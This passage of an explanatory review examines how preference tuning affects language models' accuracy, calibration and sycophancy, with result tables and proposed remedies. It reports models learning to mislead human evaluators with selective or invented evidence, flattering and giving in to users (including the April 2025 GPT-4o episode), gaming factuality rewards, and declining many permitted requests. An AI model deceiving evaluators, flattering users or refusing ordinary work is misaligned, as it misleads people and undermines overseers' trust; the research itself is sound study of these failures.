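| Model | Accuracy, main results | Accuracy, appendix | Confident errors, main results | Confident errors, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 35.8% → 47.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 63 → 1,630 |
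| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 41.2% → 51.4% | 50 → 1,768 | 92 → 924 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 39.3% → 51.3% | 38 → 596 | 23 → 672 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | – | 56 → 560 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 47.1% → 56.9% | 104 → 2,061 | 113 → 1,130 |

Both sets of results show a large rise in confident errors, but accuracy falls in one and rises in the other, and the gap between them is wide. Until Huang and colleagues explain this difference, the paper is good evidence of overconfidence but poor evidence that these models lost knowledge.

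How much confident errors increase also depends on the prompt. The base models saw two solved examples before each question, while the instruction-tuned models saw the question in their usual chat format. To see how much this mattered, the researchers also gave the instruction-tuned models the question without the chat format.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned, chat format | Instruction-tuned, bare question |
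|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes inside the models account for most of the rise. Their numbers barely support this for Mistral and contradict it for Qwen and Llama. Removing the chat format eliminated about two-thirds of Qwen's extra confident errors and 85% of Llama's. Even then the prompts differed, because the bare question came without the two solved examples. Still, all three models made at least four times as many confident errors as their base versions, so the format can't easily explain the whole effect.

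### How much of the overconfidence comes from preference tuning?

The comparisons between base and finished models can't answer this question, so Huang and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 8B, because the Allen Institute released a version of it from each training stage. Its answers to the trivia questions were about three tokens long at every stage, which makes the stages easier to compare.

| Tülu 3 8B | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
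|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 63 | 4% |
| After instruction tuning | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 852 | 13% |

DPO added 363 (46%) of the 789 extra confident errors, more than either instruction tuning or reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which together added the rest. A developer could therefore skip preference tuning and still end up with an overconfident model.

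Instruction tuning on answers that contain facts a model hasn't already learned can teach it to guess. Becker and colleagues tested this by varying the share of factual claims in the examples that Qwen3 4B had learned before tuning. When it had learned none of them, 39.1% of the claims in its biographies were supported, compared with 51.8% when it had learned all of them, though in that case it also declined many more requests.

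Another series of models, built on Mistral 7B, gives a much larger but misleading estimate of DPO's effect, with confident errors rising from 13 to 655. The instruction-tuned version had so few before DPO because it answered in full sentences, and the many possible ways to phrase a sentence lowered its average confidence. With the threshold at 80% instead of 95%, it already had 1,473 confident errors, compared with 1,341 for the base model.

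Huang and colleagues also ran DPO themselves on Mistral 7B Instruct, using up to ten passes through 3,000 preference pairs.

| Passes through the pairs | Accuracy | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 1,615 |
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 |

One pass through the data changed very little, but ten lowered the model's accuracy by almost 5 points, which shows that preference tuning can damage factual recall if a developer overdoes it. This was a stress test, since developers don't normally make ten passes through so small a set. Even after ten passes, the model's MMLU score had fallen only from 62.69 to 61.76, and its score on school mathematics had not changed.

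The model made slightly more confident errors when the KL penalty was weaker, as the theory of amplification predicts. After one pass with β at 0.2, it made 1,595 confident errors, slightly fewer than before DPO, and its accuracy was 47.4%. With β at 0.05, which allows more drift, it made 1,701 and its accuracy was 46.8%.

### Mistakes that people accept

Preference tuning can also make wrong answers more convincing without making the model more certain. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human evaluators then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

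Training with human feedback made the answers more persuasive but not more accurate. The rate at which evaluators accepted incorrect answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. On the reading questions, the trained model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests evaluators tried.

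This is one of the more worrying results because the study compared the same models before and after training and found that evaluators' approval rose while accuracy did not. A developer relying on such evaluators would have seen an improvement. However, the models are small and date from 2024, and the evaluators had limited time.

### Giving in to the user

Olmo 3 became more likely to abandon correct answers, yet nothing in its preference data shows an assistant doing so. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn. A search found 11 examples in which the user made a factual correction, and there the user was typically asking for facts the first answer had missed.

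The model apparently learned to give in to objections from the models that wrote the answers. In almost half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The 32B model gave in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model. DPO teaches a model to resemble the source of the chosen answers and to differ from the source of the rejected ones, so it can pass on a tendency that no reader could find in any single pair.

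To test this explanation, the researchers trained 15 versions of Olmo 3 on answers from different pairs of models. They predicted how often each version would give in from this quantity:

ln(how often the writer of the chosen answers gives in / how often the writer of the rejected answers gives in)

The researchers used a logarithm because the reward implied by DPO is also the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. The quantity explained 76% of the variation between versions. For the two Qwen models, it is ln(22.5), or about 3.1. Training on their answers alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the quantity became −3.1 and the rate fell to 0.6%, far below the 12% measured before DPO.

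The rate rose by less than half as much when the model only imitated the chosen answers, so learning from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers was an important part of the effect. Six other preference-tuning methods had at least as large an effect as DPO.

Different preference pairs can avoid the problem. The official DPO stage of Tülu 3, in which a GPT model judged answers from a variety of models, slightly lowered the rate at which the model gave in. When the researchers replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. Judging each answer seems safer here than assuming that the larger model's answer is always better, perhaps because the judged pairs mix the habits of many models.

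### Warm models

A friendly style can make a model less accurate even without preference tuning. In 2025, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the University of Oxford trained five models, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, to sound warmer. The training used example answers rewritten in a more caring tone, with instructions to keep the content the same. They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

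The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. Warmth training raised them by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase was about 11 points when the user's message contained a false belief and about 12 when the user expressed sadness. A grieving user with a mistaken idea about a medicine would therefore be at particular risk of getting a wrong answer.

The researchers also trained models to sound colder, and those models did not show a similar rise in errors. This suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, caused the additional errors. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they could still give the right answer when the conversation was neutral.

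The study trained models on example answers instead of preference pairs, so it tested the effect of warmth, not of preference tuning. It supports the worry about preference tuning only to the extent that people's choices push models towards warmth.

### What happened to GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after the model started flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained what it thought had gone wrong.

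The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. It also thought that memory of earlier chats had worsened the problem in some cases, but had no evidence that this was true in general.

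Before the release, OpenAI got good results from its automated tests and from a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users in the trial seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to testers' impressions. It would treat problems such as unreliability, deception and poor personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the metrics are good. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

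The episode is strong evidence that a preference score can rise while a model gets worse, since the users in the trial were the people whose preferences OpenAI was trying to satisfy. It is weaker evidence about factual accuracy, because OpenAI's account gives no accuracy scores from before and after the update. Several things also changed at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

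### How general is the trade-off?

The loss of accuracy from preference tuning seems to depend on the preference pairs and on how hard the developer optimizes. Tests that isolate preference tuning give conflicting results, which suggests the loss is avoidable.

| Model and preference tuning | Knowledge | Confident errors | Giving in to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, official DPO | Slightly better in a development version | – | Much worse |
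| Tülu 3 8B, official DPO | – | Much worse | Slightly better |
| Mistral 7B, one pass of DPO | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | – |
| Mistral 7B, ten passes of DPO | Worse | Worse | – |

The tuning method matters as well. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, DPO, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) and ORPO, which combines instruction tuning and preference tuning in one step. DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, while PPO struck the best balance between conciseness and proactivity. An AI judge did the scoring, with human studies to validate it. This is evidence against the idea that DPO is especially bad for accuracy, but it doesn't show whether any of the four methods left a model more accurate than it was before tuning.

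All the models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and those in Wen and colleagues' study were about the same size. Larger models store more knowledge, so they should guess less often. But size alone doesn't seem to solve the other problems. Qwen3 14B made more confident errors than Qwen3 8B in both sets of Huang and colleagues' results, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that larger models were often more likely to give in to users.

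The nearest outside evidence on Qwen's July 2025 series is fairly encouraging. Becker and colleagues compared its 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with a version they built from Qwen's base model of the same size, using a large public set of instructions and no preference tuning. In biographies, 60.5% of the official model's claims were supported, compared with 34.4% for the other version. On other subjects, the shares were 85.9% and 79.1%. The official model declined to write 243 of the 500 biographies and the other version declined one, so whatever preference tuning Qwen used did not stop the model from declining requests. However, the two versions differ in many other ways, and Becker and colleagues caution that the official model may have been trained on the test material.

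Frontier models have also become far more reliable while developers continue to compete for users' votes. Scores on AA-Omniscience, for example, have risen steeply since November 2025, and Arena's voters have tended to prefer newer models to older ones. So a developer can improve a model's reliability and its appeal to users at the same time. But better training on facts could be hiding a loss of accuracy from preference tuning, as it could with the July Qwen model's gain on SimpleQA.

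Loss of calibration is the hardest effect to judge in current models, because developers seldom publish calibration figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the reports and model cards for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report included calibration results, but later releases have not.

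## How can a model be tuned to preferences and stay accurate?

Developers can keep a preference-tuned model accurate by training it to favor true answers over merely pleasing ones. They can change the preference data, the reward, or the training objective (the formula that training optimizes). Any of these changes can fail, so developers also need to test the model before and after preference tuning.

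| Remedy | Where it acts | Evidence | Effect on preference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people write the prompts and judge the answers | Data | Untested | Unknown |
| More weight on cases where the user is wrong | Data | Untested | Unknown |
| Penalty for endorsing false beliefs | Reward | A proof, plus a 2024 experiment with a similar penalty | Unknown |
| Reward for true and relevant claims | Reward | One model, six tests | Slight gain |
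| Reward that makes guessing costly | Reward | Several small models | Not in the main results |
| F-DPO | Objective | Seven models | Mostly gains or no change |
| Bounded-margin DPO | Objective | Mainly one model | Not in the main results |

### Changing the preference data

One proposal is to have people other than the prompt's writer judge the answers. This should reduce sycophancy if the author-coupling conjecture of Shapira and colleagues is right. Suppose one person in five believes that antibiotics cure colds. When users who state this belief judge the answers to their own prompts, they all share the mistake, but if the developer gives those answers to randomly chosen raters, only about one in five will.

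Using independent raters instead of users would help less with mistakes that most people make, and not at all if the raters favor agreement because it seems kinder. Independent raters also don't know what the user was hoping for, and the developer has to pay them for judgments that users give for free. The size of the benefit will remain unknown until someone trains two reward models that differ only in who did the judging.

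Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest two other changes, also untested. One is to recruit a more representative pool of annotators. The other is to check how often the user is right in the data, then give more weight to the kinds of cases where an assistant should disagree. Suppose the more agreeable answer wins 80% of comparisons when the user is right and 30% when the user is wrong. If the user is right in 900 comparisons and wrong in 100, the more agreeable answer wins 75% of the time overall, and a reward model could do well by favoring agreement in general. If the two kinds of comparisons are weighted equally, the more agreeable answer wins only 55% of the time, so favoring agreement helps the reward model much less.

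Reweighting works only if raters choose well in the cases that are given more weight. On moral and personal questions, visitors to Chatbot Arena chose poorly, favoring agreement most strongly when the user was wrong. Giving those votes more weight would make the problem worse. The visitors also favored agreement more when the stakes were high. The more agreeable answer's win rate was then 16.3 points above the less agreeable answer's, compared with 7.8 points when the stakes were low. Among the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, the gap was smaller when the stakes were high (2.9 points) than when they were low (12.5 points). A developer would therefore have to examine its own data before deciding what to reweight, and it may need different raters for some topics.

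*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes another approach, which needs no raters. The model first answers a plain question, and training then teaches it to give the same answer when the user says they like a wrong option, such as 5 for 2 + 2. The answers must be fresh ones from the model being trained, because imitating an older, weaker model could reduce its abilities. This method can protect an answer that the model already gets right, but if the plain answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat the error more consistently.

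### Penalizing agreement with false beliefs

A developer that can't fix the data can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ × (1 if the answer endorses a false belief, otherwise 0)

They also derive the smallest λ that stops training from making such answers more common than they were in the starting model. In terms of the KL weight β, it is

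λ = β × log(M₁ / M₀), or 0 if that is negative

where M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's endorsing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its other answers. If every endorsing answer earns 0.5 more than every correction, λ is 0.5 whatever the value of β. The penalty cancels the advantage, and a model that endorsed the belief 30% of the time before training still does so 30% of the time afterwards.

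When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty, λ, depends on how hard the developer optimizes. Suppose, as before, that endorsing answers all earn 1, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and 10% earn 3. With β at 2, λ is about 0.40. If the developer optimizes harder, with β at 0.5, λ is zero because training reduces sycophancy without a penalty.

The penalty lowers the scores of all answers that endorse the false belief in a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change how those answers rank against each other, or how the corrections do. A model can therefore still learn that people prefer a clear correction to a muddled one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that endorse false beliefs no more often than the starting model, this penalty gives the one closest to the result of ordinary preference tuning. That is a good theoretical reason to expect only a small drop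 in preference scores, but they leave measuring the drop to future work. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal made the answers a reward model selected less sycophantic.

The smallest penalty only keeps sycophancy from increasing. The developer has to subtract more to reduce it below its starting level. In the first example, with β at 0.5, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 would cut the share of endorsing answers from 30% to 14%.

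Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation, and the values might not work for new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single λ for all prompts where the user is wrong. This keeps average sycophancy across these prompts from rising, but the model could still become more sycophantic on some of them if it became less so on others.

The harder problem is building a detector that recognizes when a user's belief is false and the answer endorses it. The detector could be an AI judge, a small model trained for the purpose, or a probe that reads the language model's internal activity. An answer can support a belief without stating it, for example by mentioning only the evidence in its favor. If the detector misses such answers, training will make them more common, because they escape the penalty. If it mistakes true beliefs for false ones, the model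 will learn to contradict users who are right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an AI grader that matched experts' judgments on 92.9% of 99 examples it had not seen, which gives some idea of how accurate a detector could be. A detector would probably do worse during training, because training in effect searches for outputs that the detector misjudges.

### Rewarding facts without inviting short or irrelevant answers

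The agreement penalty covers only errors that users introduce. To reduce errors that the model introduces, a developer can reward true statements. A simple measure for long answers is precision, the share of claims that are true. But rewarding precision alone encourages short or evasive answers, because a single safe sentence can score 100%.

Adding a reward for the number of facts creates a different loophole. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe a model that they asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then added a large number of correct facts about immigration law. Their reward for an answer therefore has three parts:

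reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number of those claims that a web search supports. The first part rewards precision, and the second rewards detail. For the third, an AI judge checks that the answer is relevant and helpful by comparing it with one from a reference model.

The weights λ and μ determine which answer scores higher. Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, all true, and a long one makes 40, of which 30 are true. Only the long answer beats the reference answer. With λ at 0.01 and μ at 0.1, the short answer scores about 0.93 and the long one 0.87. If λ rises to 0.1 and μ stays the same, the long one leads by about 1.18 to 1.15.

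Chen and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several versions of this reward. The table shows averages over six tests of long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

| Training | Precision | True claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
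| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision-only model gave more facts, but its answers scored lower with the judge, apparently because some of the facts had little to do with the question. At an earlier stage, when the researchers trained the model to imitate its own most precise answers, it did take the shortcut of saying less, and true claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

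Relevance mattered more than detail, and Chen and colleagues set the weight on detail to zero in the version they present as their main result. That version halved the number of unsupported claims and still won slightly more than half of its comparisons. DPO on pairs chosen for their precision reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. So a large gain in accuracy can come with a large loss in preference or none, depending on what else the training rewards.

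This is the most direct evidence that accuracy and appeal can rise together, though no human judged either one. Chen and colleagues did not use human fact-checkers, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. The win rate also varied from 47.1% to 65.2% across the six tests. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines similar components differently, adding a preference reward model and a length penalty to a reward for facts.

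### Making "I don't know" worth more than a wrong guess

For short questions, the simplest remedy is to penalize wrong answers more than declining to answer during training, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

Training uses GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. Declining scores above the group's average when the other answers are wrong, so it becomes more likely, and below the average when they are correct, so it becomes less likely. A reward of 0 for declining therefore teaches the model to decline only where it would otherwise fail. With a reward of −1 for everything except a correct answer, training treats admitting ignorance the same as answering wrongly.

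The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over four sets of factual questions that it answered without looking anything up.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| +1 correct, −1 anything else | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| +1 correct, 0 declined, −1 wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

A developer who looked only at the share of correct answers would choose the second model, which is wrong almost two-thirds of the time. The third model's accuracy is about one point lower than the original's, but it makes fewer than half as many errors.

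Rewarding a model too much for declining to answer can reduce its correct answers as well as its wrong ones. In one test where the model could read retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues raised the reward for declining from 0 to 0.5. Wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but correct ones fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for declining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

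Teaching a model to decline questions by imitating examples is riskier than teaching it with rewards. Wei and colleagues tried R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it can't answer. The original model solved 83.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. The model trained with rewards solved 84.6%.

A fixed penalty for wrong answers suits only one kind of user. Someone settling a bet may want the model's best guess, while a pharmacist may want an answer only if it is almost certainly right. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) let the user state a required accuracy in the prompt. Under the scoring rule they take from Kalai and colleagues, a wrong answer loses 1 point when the target is 50% and 9 points when it is 90%.

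An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed, and He and colleagues traced the failure to how GRPO normalizes rewards. Suppose half the answers to a question are correct and half are wrong. Their rewards are +1 and −1 with a target of 50%, and +1 and −9 with a target of 90%. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both sets into +1 and −1, so the larger penalty for errors has no effect on training. He and colleagues leave out the division. They also gradually scale down the rewards for high targets during training, because those rewards would otherwise make it unstable.

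Raising the confidence target from 10% to 90% made a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters decline about 49% of questions, up from 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. On SimpleQA Verified, a larger model with 30 billion parameters fell short of its targets by 37 percentage points on average, no better than a model trained only for correct answers. The larger model declined more often, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. A model can apparently learn to respond to a confidence target without being able to distinguish the obscure questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

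He and colleagues also compare their method with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence as a number and leaves the decision to a separate rule. RLCR did about as well overall, and users can use the number to decide how much to trust an answer. But the confidence values came only in steps of 0.1, so nobody could set a threshold between them.

The main results of these papers don't include preference scores. Users may well dislike a model that declines half of their questions, even if they would be worse off with its guesses. A developer could limit this dissatisfaction by letting the model search for an answer before declining.

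### Changing what DPO learns from each pair

The remedies so far need a reward during training. A developer that uses DPO can correct the preference pairs instead. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, introduce a method called F-DPO, which works in three steps:

1. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, labels each answer as factual or hallucinated.
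2. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It leaves all other pairs in their original order.
3. Where the chosen answer is now factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, training demands a wider margin between them.

The ordinary DPO loss is −log σ(m), where m is the margin. F-DPO changes it to

loss = −log σ(m − βλ)

for the pairs in step 3, and leaves it alone for the rest. The main experiments set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, a common choice, βλ is 10. At a margin of 5, ordinary DPO has almost stopped pushing the two answers apart, with a strength of 0.007. F-DPO still pushes with a strength of 0.993.

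Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, some with errors deliberately inserted using a language model. The table shows the share of answers to new prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy.

| Model | Before | After standard DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
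| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO made five of the seven models less accurate, which adds to the evidence that the choice of pairs matters. F-DPO did better than standard DPO on all seven, and better than the original model on all except Gemma 2 2B.

For Qwen2-7B, swapping the misordered pairs alone lowered the rate from 23.8% to 17.6%, widening the margin alone lowered it to 15.0%, and doing both lowered it to 8.2%. Swapping is easier to adopt because it only requires relabeling the data.

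F-DPO did little harm to helpfulness. On prompts like those in training, an AI judge rated all seven models more helpful after F-DPO than before. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B's helpfulness fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10, while the other six models stayed level or improved. Qwen3-8B's rate of hallucinated answers also rose there, from 1.7% to 3.0%. It had made few errors on AlpacaEval to begin with, and its large improvement on the main test did not carry over.

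GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged most of the results, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. Results on TruthfulQA, a fixed-answer test about common misconceptions, give some reassurance. Qwen2.5-14B chose the true option 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

Chaduvula and colleagues also told the judge to mark vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated. An honest "I'm not certain" could easily get that label, and F-DPO would then teach the model to prefer a definite answer. Developers who want a model to decline when it doesn't know would need a third label for such answers.

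### Capping the margin

F-DPO widens margins, and Huang and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that wide margins cause overconfidence. Their bounded-margin version of DPO sets a ceiling instead:

loss = −log σ(the smaller of m and M), where M = 3.8 × exp(−H / log V)

H is the entropy of the starting model's prediction, a measure of how uncertain that prediction is, and V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Once the margin m reaches the ceiling M, widening m further no longer lowers the loss, so training on that pair stops. M is 3.8 when the starting model puts all its probability on one token and falls to about 1.4 when it gives every token the same probability. By the Bradley–Terry formula, those margins correspond to preferring the chosen answer about 98% and 80% of the time.

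On Mistral 7B Instruct, the ceiling made the most difference when training went on too long. After eight passes through the preference pairs, the bounded version made 1,559 confident errors, 35.3% fewer than the 2,409 made by standard DPO, and its accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 43.8%. After one pass, the error counts were closer, at 1,591 and 1,630, because few margins had reached the ceiling. In four single-pass comparisons on Mistral and Llama models, the ceiling reduced confident errors by 2.4% to 10.8%. It made no real difference on Qwen3-8B, whose margins had not grown excessively.

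A developer could get most of this benefit by stopping standard DPO after one pass. The ceiling is more useful when a developer can't tell in advance how much training is too much. It also only partly protected calibration. Between the first and tenth passes, the calibration error rose from 0.279 to 0.363 with the ceiling, and from 0.282 to 0.410 without it.

F-DPO widens margins and the ceiling limits them, but the two may not conflict in practice. F-DPO widens margins only where one answer is labeled true and the other false, while the ceiling is lowest where the model is unsure. Chaduvula and colleagues counted errors but did not measure confidence, so F-DPO could have reduced the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to detect.

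Fixing overconfidence after training seems harder. Huang and colleagues tried five methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the best removed 8.3% of confident errors. An instruction to express uncertainty removed 5.6%, but the model kept only 65.2% of its correct answers.

### What a release would need to report

To show that preference tuning improved a model without a hidden loss, a developer would need to publish four measurements, each taken just before and after the tuning.

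| Measurement | What to publish | Loss it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | Win rate of the tuned version over the untuned one, with style control, the number of votes and the average length of answers | Longer or neater answers with no better content |
| Factual accuracy | Separate shares of correct, wrong and declined answers, plus counts of true and unsupported claims in long answers | More guessing |
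| Calibration | Calibration error and the number of confident wrong answers | Confidence that no longer warns of errors |
| Sycophancy | How often the model accepts a user's false claim, and how often it rejects a true one | Giving in to users, or contradicting them too readily |

Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions. Before preference tuning, it gets 540 right and 200 wrong and declines 260. Afterwards, it gets 560 right and 390 wrong and declines 50. A model card with only the accuracy score would show a rise from 54% to 56%. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the score falls from 34% to 17% of the maximum.

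Sycophancy tests need a similar safeguard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages that vary in topic, how the user applies pressure, what is at stake and how open the user seems to correction. The claims in the messages are false, disputed or impossible to verify, so a model that disagreed with everybody might do well. A developer should therefore add messages in which the user is right. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* uses another check, testing the model on the same questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion.

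Developers publish only some of these measurements. None of the nine releases that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed included calibration results, so none provides all four. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests.

Outside organizations provide some of the missing information. Arena publishes style-controlled votes, and Artificial Analysis subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declined ones. But they normally have access only to the finished model, so they can't measure what preference tuning changed. Anyone can measure this for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 by running all four tests on the models released from each training stage. A company that wants to keep its intermediate models private could run the tests itself and publish the scores from before and after preference tuning.
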